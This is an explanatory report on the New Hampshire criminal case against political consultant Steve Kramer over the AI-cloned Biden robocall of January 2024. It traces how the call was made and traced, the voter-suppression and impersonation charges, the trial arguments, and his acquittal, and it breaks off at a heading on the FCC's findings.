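# New Hampshire's prosecution of Steve Kramer over the fake Biden robocall

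## The fake Biden call and how it was traced to Kramer

On the evening of Sunday, January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a robocall, an automatically dialed call that plays a recorded message. A voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's asked them to save their vote for November. It was a voice clone, synthetic speech that software produces to sound like a particular person. Steve Kramer, a political consultant from New Orleans, admitted arranging the call and said he had meant it as a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). The state charged him with felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate, under laws that do not mention AI. On June 13, 2025, a jury in Belknap County acquitted him of all 22 charges, according to *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls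 found not guilty* (2025), a report by NHPR, the state's public radio network.

### A primary that the national party disowned

The standing of the election was in dispute. New Hampshire had held the first presidential primary for more than a century, and state law requires its primary to come before any similar contest. In December 2022 Biden directed the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which sets the party's primary calendar and decides which delegates to seat at its convention, to reorder the calendar in favor of voters of color. The DNC put South Carolina first. New Hampshire defied the new calendar, as NHPR's *DNC restores NH's delegates after a nominating event unknown to many Democrats* (2024) recounts, and the secretary of state set the primary for January 23, ahead of South Carolina's.

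The co-chairs of the DNC's rules committee, Moore and Roosevelt (2024), replied in a January 5 letter to the state party that the January 23 vote would award no delegates and that the party must teach the public that the event was non-binding and "meaningless". Three days later, John Formella, New Hampshire's attorney general, ordered the committee to stop. His office argued in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Unlawful Voter Suppression Cease-and-Desist Order* (2024) that the primary was a real election whatever the DNC did about delegates, and that telling voters otherwise was a false statement and an attempt to deter them from voting. The order cited RSA 659:40, III, the voter-suppression statute that the office later used against Kramer, whose call went out thirteen days after the order.

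Biden did not campaign in New Hampshire or appear on the ballot. Some of the state's leading Democrats ran a write-in campaign for him, and he won easily. NHPR's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024) puts his write-in total at more than 79,000, from the secretary of state's count. Biden received 79,100 votes (63.8 percent), Minnesota congressman Dean Phillips 24,377 (19.7 percent), and author Marianne Williamson 5,106 (4.0 percent).

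The DNC then largely relented. On April 27 the state party held a small nominating event with only Biden on the ballot; several members of the party's state committee told the Associated Press they had not known it was a primary. The rules committee accepted this as sufficient and voted on April 30 to seat the whole delegation. *Democrats restore New Hampshire's convention delegates after party-run nominating event* (Cohen, 2024) lists 25 pledged delegates and nine automatic ones. "No punishment. No penalties. We win!" wrote Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state party. Formally, though, the delegates came from the April event, not the January primary. People could later quote the DNC to call the primary meaningless, or cite state law and the more than 100,000 ballots cast to call it real.

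### Script, voice and phone number

Most of what the public knows about how the call was made comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone and broadcast services. Its staff subpoenaed the emails and interviewed Kramer, and its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), which fined him, sets out the sequence of events almost hour by hour.

On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a robocall company, to place about 25,000 calls that Sunday night. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to Paul Carpenter, a magician then living in New Orleans. Kramer told investigators that he wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase and got people's attention. At 10:13, Carpenter sent back two versions of the audio. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 through Venmo that day.

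Carpenter had made the recording with ElevenLabs' text-to-speech service. According to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024), he repeated the process for a reporter and said that the original had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost $1. In *How a magician who has never voted found himself at the center*, by CNN's Tolan, de Puy Kamp and Lah, he put the time at "five minutes, ten tops". Either estimate is consistent with the 76 minutes between the two emails. Carpenter did web design and other freelance jobs between magic performances, and had a hobbyist's interest in AI.

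Carpenter also said that he had not known what the recording was for. He had already done two jobs for Kramer in the voice of Senator Lindsey Graham, apparently for automated opinion polls, and he assumed that Kramer worked for the people whose voices he was copying. In an Associated Press story that CKOM carried, he recalled the Biden job as a way to spare the candidate a trip to a recording studio. Carpenter had an interest in telling it this way, and a script in which Biden asks Democrats not to vote might have made him hesitate. But he said that he had never cast a ballot and thought of the work as "another gig", and Kramer has also said that Carpenter did not know how the audio would be used.

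Kramer spoofed the call, meaning he made it display a false caller number. He wanted a number with a New Hampshire area code, because people there would be more likely to answer, and one that belonged to someone in the Biden write-in effort. He chose the number of Sullivan, the treasurer of the political committee behind that effort, whom he found in federal campaign filings. The FCC's order doesn't name her. Kramer told investigators the choice was "a deliberate move by me". With his permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing line telling listeners to call Sullivan's number if they wanted no more calls.

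On Saturday, Voice Broadcasting received Kramer's list of people who had voted in the February 2020 Democratic primary. It received the audio about half an hour later. Kramer told the company to start calling at 6:15 on Sunday evening, finish by 8:45, and play the message to both people and answering machines. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, a Texas company under the same ownership. Life passed the calls to telephone providers, one of which, Lingo Telecom, also of Texas, put many of the calls onto the network.

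At about 6:17 p.m., Sullivan got a call from a man who had just received a political call from her number. She thought little of it. By 8 p.m., while she was out at dinner, she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. She called one back and reached a woman who said that President Biden had called her and that she wanted her name off the list. Sullivan left the dinner and spent that night and the next day trying to correct the message for as many people as she could.

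For some time, nobody outside the companies knew how many calls were made. Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, estimated between 5,000 and 25,000, and the press reported figures across that range. The FCC later counted 9,581 calls, all placed by 7:12 p.m. Its count is based on Life's answers to a subpoena and is by far the best figure available, but it does not measure how many people listened to the end.

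### The words of the message

The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), issued that October in a civil suit against Kramer, contains a transcript of the call. Apart from a line about removal from the list, the message is eight sentences long. It opens with the date of the primary and a complaint that Republicans have been pushing Democratic and nonpartisan voters to take part in theirs ("What a bunch of malarkey"). The speaker then tells listeners, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." He says that Democrats will need help up and down the ticket, and that voting on Tuesday only helps the Republicans to elect Donald Trump again. The last sentence is "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." The speaker never gives a name, so only the voice, the catchphrase and the caller ID indicated who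 was supposedly calling.

None of the call's eight sentences states that a person who votes in the primary may not vote in November, though accounts of the call often give the impression that one does. Ramer (2024) wrote in the Associated Press article *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden* that the messages "falsely suggested" this, and the FCC went a little further, finding that the recording "falsely conveyed" that a voter could not take part in both elections. Listeners could easily infer this, since there is no point in saving a vote if they can vote in both elections. Formella's office evidently expected some voters to make that inference, because its first public notice assured them that voting in the primary would not prevent them from voting in November.

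But the words could also mean only that a primary vote would be wasted. A Democrat might naturally say "We know the value of voting Democratic when our votes count" about a contest from which the DNC had promised to take no delegates. On this reading, the call gave people political advice and deceived them mainly about who was speaking, whereas on the first reading it misinformed them about their right to vote.

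It is now hard to establish how listeners reacted to the call. The three voters who brought the civil suit, James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich, each realized that the caller was not Biden and went on to vote, but their conduct does not show how many other people stayed home. A candidate can win by forty points and still lose votes to a trick, so the size of Biden's win does not establish, as Kramer has argued, that the call suppressed no votes.

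### From the phone companies to Kramer

Sullivan reported the calls to the attorney general's office on the morning of Monday, January 22. The office announced an investigation the same day in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024). It thought the voice was artificial and the number spoofed. It told voters to disregard the message and asked recipients to write in with the date, time and content.

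Investigators were able to trace the calls, although Kramer had assured Carpenter by phone that nobody could trace a spoofed call. Spoofing changes the number on the recipient's screen, but each company that carries a call still has a record of which company or customer handed it over, and investigators can follow those records backward. The Industry Traceback Group, the telephone industry's body for this work, traced the calls to Lingo, which identified Life as the customer. On February 6, about two weeks after the calls, Formella publicly named Life Corporation and its founder, Walter Monk, as the source. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024) records, for the same day, a cease-and-desist order to Life under the voter-suppression statute, subpoenas to Life, Lingo and others, and a separate FCC warning to Lingo, which had by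 then cut off Life's service.

Formella would not yet say whether Life had acted for someone else. Life's reply to the FCC's subpoena is dated February 7 and identifies Kramer as Voice Broadcasting's client. If that date applies to the whole reply, federal investigators had Kramer's name more than two weeks before the public did.

The public learned of Kramer's role on February 23, when NBC News published Carpenter's account along with text messages, call logs and Venmo records he had supplied. The records showed that Kramer had sent him a link to a news story about the robocall the morning after it went out, with the message "Shhhhhhh". Carpenter said he had deleted all their emails at Kramer's request, but Kramer still had his copies and turned them over to the FCC under subpoena in March.

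Three days after the NBC story, Kramer confirmed to Ramer that he had paid for the recording and was behind the call. He said that he had planned to stay silent until after South Carolina's primary and that the phone companies had not known what he was doing. In a recorded interview of more than two hours with the FCC and the attorney general's office on February 29, he took responsibility for the script, the voter list and the choice of Sullivan's number. "I believe in my actions and I did them deliberately", he told them. By the time Formella announced the indictment on May 23, there was little doubt that Kramer had arranged the call.

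### The Phillips campaign

Kramer had just been working for Phillips, one of Biden's opponents, so it was fair to ask whether he had arranged the call for someone. Phillips was on the New Hampshire ballot, and fewer write-in votes for Biden would have helped him. His campaign had hired Kramer to gather the voter signatures Phillips needed to appear on the ballot in New York and Pennsylvania, and it reported paying Kramer $259,946 in December and January. The Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him* breaks this down into two payments of $112,353 for New York and two of $17,620 for Pennsylvania. According to the campaign, Kramer's work had also included a robocall in Phillips's own voice.

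In January, before anyone had named Kramer, Phillips told an interviewer that if one of his supporters was behind the fake call, "I'd be the first to denounce it." CNN reported the remark in *Phillips campaign distances itself from consultant who allegedly commissioned fake Biden robocall*. When the NBC story came out, Phillips called the behavior "despicable" and said he did not know Kramer. In the same statement, he attacked the Democratic Party for keeping challengers like himself off state ballots. His press secretary said that if Kramer had made the call, he had done so on his own initiative, and that the campaign's relationship with him had ended several weeks earlier.

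Kramer has consistently denied that the Phillips campaign was involved. It "had no idea I was doing this", he said in a radio interview that February, and his contract with it was a separate matter. His denial is weak evidence, since he presents the fake call as his own act of conscience and is unlikely to say that a client ordered it. However, none of the records cited here connects Phillips or his staff with the call. NBC News, which had seen Carpenter's messages and payment records, reported no evidence that the campaign had directed it. The emails and texts that the FCC describes were between Kramer, Carpenter and Voice Broadcasting, and the money for the recording came from Kramer's father. In May 2024 the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) still described the inquiry into "other potentially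 responsible parties" as open.

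## The charges and what the state had to prove

Formella's office based the criminal case on 13 of the people who had received the call. For each recipient, it charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate, 26 charges in all, and filed both charges in the county where the recipient lived. When the New Hampshire Department of Justice announced the case on May 23, 2024, the charges covered five recipients in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack.

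Grand juries in the different counties had returned separate indictments earlier that month, according to NHPR's *Political operative linked to AI Biden robocalls facing charges in NH*. The Belknap Superior Court docket, *State v. Steven Kramer* (2024), shows that the grand jury there indicted Kramer only on the felonies and that prosecutors filed the misdemeanor charges themselves. The docket labels each felony "Bribing Voter Suppression" because one section of the election code covers both offenses, but nobody accused Kramer of bribing voters.

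Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanor up to a year in jail. Kramer first appeared in court on June 5, 2024, in Laconia, and pleaded not guilty to the six Belknap charges (*Political consultant behind fake Biden AI robocall pleads not guilty*). Assistant Attorney General Brendan O'Donnell, who was prosecuting the case, asked for $10,000 in cash bail, arguing that Kramer traveled often and kept homes in several states. Kramer's lawyer, Tom Reid, wanted the court to release him on his promise to return. "Traveling a lot doesn't make someone a flight risk," Reid said, according to NHPR's *Political consultant behind fake Biden robocalls posts bail on some criminal charges* (2024). The court sided with O'Donnell, and Kramer posted bail.

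The state eventually tried him once, in Belknap County, on 11 felonies and 11 misdemeanors, so the charges involving two recipients were left out. These were probably the charges from Merrimack County, the county with two pairs. In September 2024, the docket marked four related cases from other counties "Consolidation" and two others, with numbers beginning 217, only "Cross Reference". The prefix 217 belongs to Merrimack County, as the case number in Merrimack Superior Court's *State of New Hampshire v. Logan Clegg* shows. The docket gives no reason for keeping the charges separate, and it is unclear what later became of them.

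The remaining counts were nearly identical except for the recipient's name. Kramer had sent everyone the same recording, so a juror who doubted part of the state's case for one voter would probably doubt it for all eleven.

### Voter suppression

The third paragraph of RSA 659:40, published by the New Hampshire General Court (the state legislature) as *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, prohibits "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" based on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information". On each felony count, the state had to prove every element of the offense beyond a reasonable doubt: that Kramer acted knowingly, that he attempted to prevent or deter another person from voting, and that he used deceptive or misleading grounds to do it.

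Because the offense is an attempt, the state did not have to prove that the calls kept anyone from voting. Even if every named recipient had voted on January 23, the crime, if there was one, would have been complete when the calls went out. Kramer's point that Biden won easily was therefore not a direct defense to the charge.

Knowledge looked easy to prove because Kramer had told investigators that he wrote the script, supplied the voter list and acted deliberately. Attempt was harder to prove because, in ordinary usage, attempting something means trying to bring it about. Kramer said his purpose was to warn the country about AI, and someone can know that a message may keep a few listeners at home without sending it for that purpose. But he could have had both purposes. A demonstration that a fake can mislead voters works best if it misleads some of them, and a man who sends thousands of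 people a message telling them not to vote on Tuesday would seem to be trying to stop them from voting, whatever he hopes will come of it later.

For the deceptive grounds, the state offered three alternatives. According to the indictments, which CNN's *Political consultant behind fake Biden AI robocall faces charges in New Hampshire* quotes, the message hid where the call came from, or deceived listeners with an artificial version of a candidate's voice, or gave them misleading information. These correspond to Sullivan's phone number, the voice clone and the script. (New Hampshire also has a separate rule against misrepresenting the origin of a campaign call, which the New Hampshire General Court's *Misrepresenting Origin of Campaign Call* sets out, but the charges did not rest on it.)

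Having alternatives helped the state because the script was ambiguous. The statute's examples of voter suppression include giving voters false information about the date, time, place or manner of an election, but the call gave the correct date. They also include trying to get people not to vote by giving them information known to be false or misleading, which fits the call well if "save your vote" meant that people could vote only once. A juror who heard only political advice in those words might find nothing misleading in them, yet could still convict over the false number or the false voice.

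Basing the voter-suppression charges on the disguised source of the call posed a difficulty, because a false caller ID gives nobody a reason to skip an election, although it makes people readier to believe whoever supplies one. Prosecutors could fairly answer that the advice was persuasive because it seemed to come from Biden, and that few Democrats would have taken it from a consultant in New Orleans. They also took a risk by describing the voice as that of "a candidate." The voter-suppression statute does not require proof that the defendant imitated a candidate, but this wording made Biden's candidacy an issue in the felony counts as well.

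### Whether the primary was an election

Although more than 100,000 people had voted, the state had to worry about the words "another person's voting" because of the definitions in its own election code. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Provisions*, the chapter that defines the code's terms, makes a presidential primary one of three types of state election and defines it as "an election to choose delegates to a national party convention". An election must be a direct vote "conducted under the election laws", which excludes caucuses and conventions.

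The January primary was a direct vote under state law, but the DNC had refused to award any delegates based on the result. It was therefore arguable whether the primary was a vote "to choose delegates", and a strictly literal reading of the definition might exclude it.

The state had the better of this argument. The definition can just as naturally describe the purpose state law gives a contest, regardless of what a party later does with the result. Under the literal reading, a national party could remove the criminal law's protection from New Hampshire's voters by writing a letter. The central sentence of the voter-suppression statute also refers to deterring a person from "voting" and doesn't use the word "election". But a jury would decide the case, and jurors who already thought the primary had been for show could find the literal reading attractive.

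### Impersonating a candidate

The misdemeanor has fewer elements. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Impersonation of Candidates*, a person commits it by placing a telephone call in which he or she "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". The statute does not mention knowledge, but the state alleged that Kramer acted knowingly. The statute also allows a civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

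The legislature first passed this law in 2003, and its wording best fits a caller who pretends to be somebody else. Kramer did not dial any of the numbers or speak on the recording. Robocall companies placed the calls, and Carpenter made the audio. The New Hampshire Department of Justice therefore alleged that Kramer had acted either personally or through someone else for whose conduct he was legally responsible, so the Belknap docket adds "Criminal Liability for Conduct of Another" to each misdemeanor.

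That phrase reflects an old principle of criminal law. A person who gets someone else to carry out a forbidden act can be guilty of the offense if he has the state of mind it requires, even if the other person is innocent. If Kramer used the companies to place the calls, the law could treat the calls as his even though, as he said, the companies did not know what he was doing. The felony charges depended less on this principle because prosecutors had alleged that he "sent or caused to be sent" the message.

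Holding Kramer liable for the vendors' conduct addressed who placed the call, but the state also had to show that the caller falsely represented himself as a candidate. The message gave no name and the caller ID showed Sullivan's number, so prosecutors had to rely on the voice and the word "malarkey". In everyday terms that is probably enough, since people often recognize one another by voice on the phone. But the statute does not specify whether a person can represent himself as a candidate by voice alone.

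It also does not define "candidate", and neither does the chapter of general definitions. The campaign finance chapter does, but its definition applies only within that chapter. The present wording, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Definitions*, took effect in January 2025, a year after the call, and includes people who have filed for office, authorized nominating petitions, or raised or spent money to win. An earlier version, in Justia's *Definitions* (2019), covered anyone "publicly declared as such and for whom votes are sought in an election". The legislature also amended the section in 2023, so the wording in force on the night of the call may have differed from both.

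Biden would probably qualify under either version. He was openly running for re-election, and the write-in campaign was asking people to vote for him in that primary. The impersonation statute also refers to a "candidate for office" without requiring that the person be on the ballot in the next election, and Biden was seeking the presidency. But he had not filed in New Hampshire and was not campaigning there. Because no definition governed the offense, the defense could argue that a candidate is someone who has entered the race in question.

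Neither offense depends on AI. The voter-suppression statute took its present form in 2008, and a forged letter or a lie told on a doorstep could violate it. A human mimic could commit the impersonation offense. The state did not have to prove which software Carpenter used, or even that a computer had made the voice, as long as the jury accepted that the call was deceptive and was presented as coming from Biden. The use of AI was one of the three kinds of deception alleged in the charges. The parties disputed what Kramer was trying to do, what kind of vote the primary was, and whether Biden was a candidate, all of which would also have come up if Kramer had hired an impressionist.

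### The rulings of March 2025

Before the trial, prosecutors asked Judge Elizabeth Leonard to keep evidence of the dispute between New Hampshire and the DNC from the jury, calling it irrelevant and likely to confuse jurors. They wanted to stop Kramer from arguing that the primary had been a meaningless straw poll. The Associated Press' *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire* (2025) reports that Leonard refused in March. She held that what the DNC had done, and what Kramer made of it, could help show why he sent the calls and what he intended by them.

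If Kramer believed that the primary would decide nothing, he had less reason to want to change its result, which makes his story about a warning somewhat more plausible. The same belief could also hurt him, because a man who thinks a vote is pointless may feel free to tell others to skip it. Believing that an election does not matter is also not a defense to deterring people from voting in it. How much weight the evidence deserves is for the jury to decide. The claim that the primary was irrelevant was also awkward for Formella's office, which two weeks before the robocall had invoked the same statute against the DNC over the word "meaningless."

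Leonard granted a second request from the state, to accept as fact that New Hampshire had held its presidential primary election, as defined by law, on January 23, 2024. Lawyers call it judicial notice when a judge accepts a fact without requiring evidence of it. In an opinion on FindLaw, the New Hampshire Supreme Court quoted a manual's explanation that "there is no need to prove what everyone already knows". The fact must be beyond reasonable dispute, either because it is common knowledge or because a reliable source can readily settle it. LexPlug's *In the Matter of Tammy Rokowski and Shane Rokowski* summarizes a case that did not meet this standard, in which a trial judge had looked up the value of a couple's property online.

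In a civil case, the jury must treat a judicially noticed fact as settled. In a criminal case, New Hampshire's *Rule 201 Judicial Notice* requires the judge to tell jurors that they may accept the fact as conclusive but do not have to. This protects the right to a jury trial, because a judge who could declare an element proved would be taking part of the verdict away from the jury. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *2.02 Judicial Notice*, a model instruction for federal trials, includes the sentence "You are not required to agree with me." Leonard's instruction was to have the same effect.

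The state therefore gained a limited advantage. It did not have to prove through witnesses that the primary had taken place, and the jury would hear from the judge that it was a lawful one. But the statement she took judicial notice of was partly a legal conclusion. Nobody could seriously deny that people had cast ballots on January 23, but the words "as defined by law" bore on the point the defense wanted to contest.

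The first ruling helped the defense on that question. Leonard had admitted the DNC evidence because it might show Kramer's state of mind, which in principle has no bearing on whether an election took place. But jurors who had heard that the national party called the primary meaningless could easily consider that when deciding whether it was an election, and the judge's instruction would leave them free to do so. The defense could accept that the polls had opened and the state had counted the votes, and still ask the jury to find that this was not the kind of election the law protects.

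## The trial and the acquittal

The trial opened in Laconia on Thursday, June 5, 2025. O'Donnell told the jury the case was about "a brazen attack" on the integrity of the election. Reid, defending Kramer, used the same phrase for the DNC's initial refusal to seat the state's delegates, which he called the real attack on "your primary". The Associated Press reported that he described the robocall as Kramer's "opinion and commentary" on that refusal. Reid said Kramer "didn't see it as a real election, because it wasn't."

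Reid's argument was a clever one for a New Hampshire jury. It invited jurors to resent the national party for belittling their primary, even though his own client had urged thousands of the state's voters to save their votes for another day. The argument works only if the DNC had already damaged the primary so badly by January 21 that there was no election left for Kramer to harm.

### The state's evidence

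The prosecution began with people who had received the call. Reid had said in his opening that the message didn't tell anyone not to vote, but the first half-dozen witnesses disagreed. "How else would one take it?" asked Theodore Bosen, a retired lawyer from Berlin, New Hampshire. He said he was horrified that anybody would try to influence an election.

The voters who testified on the first day were offended by the call, but on cross-examination they all said it had not deterred them from voting. That did not defeat the felony charge, which required only an attempt. It hurt the state more that none of them had believed voting in the primary would cost them their vote in November, because prosecutors alleged that the message suggested this. Their answers do not prove that the message was harmless, since a listener can notice a false suggestion without believing it.

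The witnesses may not have been typical of the people Kramer called. In January 2024 Formella's office had asked recipients to write in, and people who report a suspicious call have usually recognized it as fake. A voter who believed the message and stayed home had little reason to contact the attorney general. If the state found its witnesses through those reports, they were likely harder to deceive than most recipients.

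Reid also asked the witnesses about the DNC. They had known about its decision to varying degrees, and some agreed they would want somebody to tell them if their vote "wasn't going to count". His questions made the robocall sound like a favor to voters, but listeners would have learned nothing about the dispute from it. None of its eight sentences mentions the DNC, the delegates or the disagreement over the calendar, and it blames only Republicans.

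O'Donnell relied heavily on signs that Kramer had tried to hide his part in the calls. Kramer had used his father's online account to pay Carpenter and invented the name of a "client" in an email to one of the companies that handled the calls. He did not approach the authorities until Carpenter had named him publicly and investigators had begun to trace the calls to him. According to the Associated Press, O'Donnell told the jurors that Kramer "knew it was wrong" and had hoped to escape the consequences.

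The evidence of Kramer's secrecy was most useful against his explanation that the call was a public-spirited warning. It doesn't show that he meant to keep anyone from voting, because he could have expected trouble over the false phone number alone.

The chair of the state Democratic Party testified on Monday, June 9, according to the list of trial coverage in *Man found not guilty on all charges at trial over AI robocalls* (2025), a report by the New Hampshire television station WMUR. Sullivan, a former chair, testified on Wednesday, June 11. She said she was confused after speaking to one of the recipients and outraged once she had heard the message. *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*, an Associated Press story in Newsday, quotes her as recalling that she thought, "Someone is trying to suppress the vote for Biden."

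Sullivan's testimony helped the state by showing that Kramer had used the number of a real person who had nothing to do with the call, and how an experienced political organizer had understood the message that same night. But she was working to get people to write in Biden's name, so she was quicker than most to see a threat to that effort.

### The defense's legal arguments

Reid's broadest argument was that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter-suppression statute did not apply to it. In support, Kramer testified that he had not been trying to influence an election because he did not consider the primary a real one, and that New Hampshire's voters were already disenfranchised when the calls went out. The timing mattered because the DNC agreed to seat the state's delegates three months later.

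The state could answer with Leonard's instruction that New Hampshire had held its primary as defined by law, though the jurors did not have to accept it. On Tuesday, June 10, the defense called David Scanlan, who oversees the state's elections as secretary of state, and asked him about the DNC's response to the primary. Scanlan said that the primary is "designed to elect delegates to go to the national convention" and that whether the national party accepts those delegates "is on them" (Litterst, *Secretary of State Scanlan testifies in trial of man accused*).

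Both sides could use this answer. Reid had gotten Scanlan, the state's chief election official, to agree that the primary exists to choose delegates and that the national party decides whether to accept them, which fit a literal reading of the election code. But Scanlan also said that New Hampshire's citizens elect the delegates, and that if the party turns them away, that is the party's responsibility and does not undo the election.

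The recipients' testimony countered Reid's claim that the message was only opinion. He was right that no sentence in it orders anyone to stay home, but the statute covers deterring people from voting as well as preventing them, and a message can deter people without giving an order. The last sentence told listeners that their vote would make a difference in November and "not this Tuesday", which is hard to read as anything but a reason to skip the primary.

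It was also odd to call the message Kramer's opinion when he had deliberately made it sound like Biden's. Voters are entitled to hear that a primary is pointless, and they may well give that view more weight coming from the president than from a consultant they have never heard of. By using Biden's voice, Kramer kept them from weighing the view according to its real source. The state had charged the false voice and the false number as separate grounds for deception, so it could accept that the words were opinion and still argue for a conviction.

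Reid's defense to the impersonation charges was that the message never included Biden's name. The obvious reply was that the voice and the word "malarkey" identified him well enough. Kramer's stated motive supported this reply, because a demonstration that AI can imitate the president works only if listeners recognize the president. Kramer could hardly claim that motive and also say that nobody in the call was pretending to be Biden. That left a narrower legal argument, that a person represents himself as a candidate only if he gives the candidate's name.

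Reid's other point, that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary, was stronger because the impersonation statute does not define "candidate". The state could respond that Biden was openly seeking re-election. Both descriptions were accurate, so the jurors had to decide what "candidate" meant, and in a criminal case doubt about that benefits the defendant.

### Kramer's claim that he was giving a warning

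Kramer explained himself only after others had exposed him. When NBC News published Carpenter's account on Friday, February 23, 2024, Kramer referred reporters to a spokesman, who declined to comment, according to an Associated Press story carried by CKOM. That Sunday, he admitted commissioning the call in a statement covered by Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024). On Monday he gave Ramer a full explanation, saying he had worried since the 2022 midterms that campaigns and outside political groups would use AI in harmful ways. Regulators were moving too slowly, he said, and he had made a New Year's resolution to do something about it himself.

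Kramer told the jury much the same story sixteen months later. He testified that people kept calling him about using AI in campaigns and that he was worried about the lack of rules. He recalled thinking, "This is going to be my one good deed this year." The consistency of his account counts slightly in his favor. But he first gave it after Carpenter had named him, and the reports of the trial mention nobody who had heard about the plan before the call went out.

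Kramer's answer to the accusation of suppressing votes changed. In February 2024, he pointed to Biden's large margin as a sign that the call had not reduced turnout. At trial, he argued that there had been no real election to influence. The two answers are compatible, but if he had thought the primary meaningless from the start, one might have expected him to say so first.

Kramer said he chose New Hampshire for the media attention and the Sunday before the vote because even people with little interest in politics would be watching. He said he spent about $500 in total and valued the resulting news coverage at $5 million. These details do little to show whether the call was a publicity stunt or an ordinary attempt at voter suppression. They fit a stunt, but a call two days before an election also leaves little time to correct it, and anyone planning a dirty trick would like it to be cheap.

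In his testimony, which WMUR quoted, Kramer also stressed that he had "no experience at all with artificial intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with his earlier work with Carpenter. The Washington Examiner reported that he had sent Carpenter a sample of Senator Graham's voice and promised a script for a "Prez poll" to go with it. Kramer may have meant only that he had no technical skill, and buying one cheap voice clone could have taught him how easy they were to get. But the earlier work also means that he was already using AI voices in politics before he made his resolution about the dangers of AI in campaigns.

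The best evidence for his account is the phone number. Sullivan testified that Kramer called her months after the primary and said he had used her number because he knew she would contact law enforcement and the media. She had done so within a day of the robocall. Someone who wanted the message to go unnoticed would hardly have displayed a well-connected Democrat's number and invited annoyed voters to call her. But a local number also made people more likely to answer, as Kramer had told the FCC.

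Sullivan did not believe him. "He tried to suppress the vote," she told the jury, and said she had felt he was trying to persuade her that he had done something good. She had reason to be angry with him and could judge his sincerity only from how he sounded on the phone, so her disbelief is weaker evidence than his explanation, which suggests that he did expect the call to come to light.

Kramer may have wanted people to discover the call but not his role in it, and his conduct fits that well. Carpenter said that Kramer told him to delete their emails and act as though nothing had happened, and assured him that the matter would disappear. Kramer said he had stayed silent because he planned to speak after the South Carolina primary on February 24. The NBC story ran the day before the primary, so if he was telling the truth, Carpenter came forward only shortly before Kramer would have. Nobody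 can now check this. The emails would have been good evidence of a planned demonstration, so it was strange to ask Carpenter to delete them, although Kramer did keep his own copies.

The call did not disclose that the voice was fake. A sentence at the end could have told listeners directly, so that they didn't have to learn it from the news. Kramer had approved an extra line at the end, but it only gave Sullivan's number. He could also have shown the danger without calling any voters, by playing the recording to a few reporters. He might answer that the press would have ignored a demonstration that reached no voters. That is plausible, but it would mean that his plan depended on deceiving real voters.

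Kramer also told the jury that his actions had probably led several states to regulate AI. By the time of his first interview, the FCC had already outlawed robocalls with AI-generated voices, and large technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement on AI and elections. The call clearly got attention, but that does not show what Kramer was trying to do, because a sincere attempt to suppress votes with a fake Biden would have alarmed regulators just as much.

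A juror could have believed that Kramer wanted to warn people and still convicted him of voter suppression, because the felony charge concerned his intent. Warning people could have been his motive, the reason he acted, and deterring voters his intent, the thing he was trying to do. Similarly, a man who pulls a fire alarm to prove that a building's exits are too narrow may sincerely care about safety, but he still means to make people leave.

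To turn the warning into a legal defense, Kramer also had to deny that he was trying to make anyone stay home. He reportedly said that he was not trying to influence an election because the primary was not a real one. That claim is about whether the votes mattered, and a person can try to stop others from casting votes he considers worthless. His testimony about intent therefore depended on the straw-poll argument. The testimony may still have helped him apart from its legal merit, since jurors who thought he meant well could have been reluctant to convict him of a felony.

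### The verdict

The jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts on Friday, June 13. As of Wednesday, prosecutors were due to cross-examine him on Thursday, before closing arguments. If the trial kept to that schedule, the jurors deliberated for about a day at most. Such a short deliberation is unsurprising because all the counts involved the same recording and the same disputes.

Jurors do not give reasons for a verdict, and the reports by the Associated Press, NHPR and WMUR quote none of them. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, described the defense's arguments about the straw poll, the missing name and Biden's candidacy and wrote that jurors "apparently agreed". This is a reasonable guess inferred from the verdict. Jurors could acquit without accepting any of these arguments if they thought the state had failed to prove some element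 of each charge beyond a reasonable doubt, and they did not all have to doubt the same element.

It is also unclear which argument the jurors would have agreed with, because none easily justifies acquittal on every count. A juror who accepted only that Biden was not a candidate could still have convicted Kramer of voter suppression over the phone number or the script. Accepting only that the primary was a straw poll would still have allowed a juror to find that Kramer impersonated a presidential candidate. Some jurors might have stretched the straw-poll argument to cover both offenses by reasoning that a contest that elects nobody has no candidates. Others may have accepted a different argument for each offense, or believed Kramer that the call was meant as a warning and not wanted to punish him for it.

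Formella thanked the jury and said his office's commitment to enforcing election laws "remains steadfast". He promised further work on the challenges that AI poses for elections, but did not say in his statement why he thought the prosecution had failed. The same reports include no comment from Kramer on the verdict. On Wednesday he had testified that he had no regrets and was "positive" he had done nothing illegal. He told the Associated Press the same day that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

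## Civil penalties and the laws available since

The FCC proposed a $6 million fine against Kramer on May 23, 2024, the day Formella announced the criminal charges, and adopted it on September 26. The fine was based on what the FCC (2024) called "apparent spoofing violations" when it announced the proposal, not on election law or the use of AI. Almost nine months after the FCC adopted the fine, Kramer told the Associated Press he would not pay it.

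### The FCC's findings

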